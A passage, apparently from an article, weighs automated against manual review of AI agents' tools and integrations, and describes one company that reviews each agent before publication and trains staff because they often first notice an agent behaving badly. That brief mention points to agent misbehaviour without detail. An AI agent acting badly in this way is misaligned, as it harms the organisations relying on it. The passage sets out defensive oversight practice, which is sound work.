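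Review that is mostly automated therefore suits public registries, where nobody could read every entry, and developers who try out many tools in sandboxes without real data or credentials. People should still review a sample of the tools and every tool that leaves the sandbox. Review that is mostly manual suits a hospital, a bank's payment team or anyone else with a few powerful tools that rarely change. Programs are still useful there for comparing versions, checking formal policies and counting routes, because people do these jobs badly.

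Most companies have agents of each kind, so they should set the level of review for each agent separately. Scott's company takes a middle course for agents that its employees build. According to Help Net Security, it reviews each agent before anyone can publish it, and also reviews each new integration. The company trains all its employees too, because they are often the first to notice an agent behaving badly.
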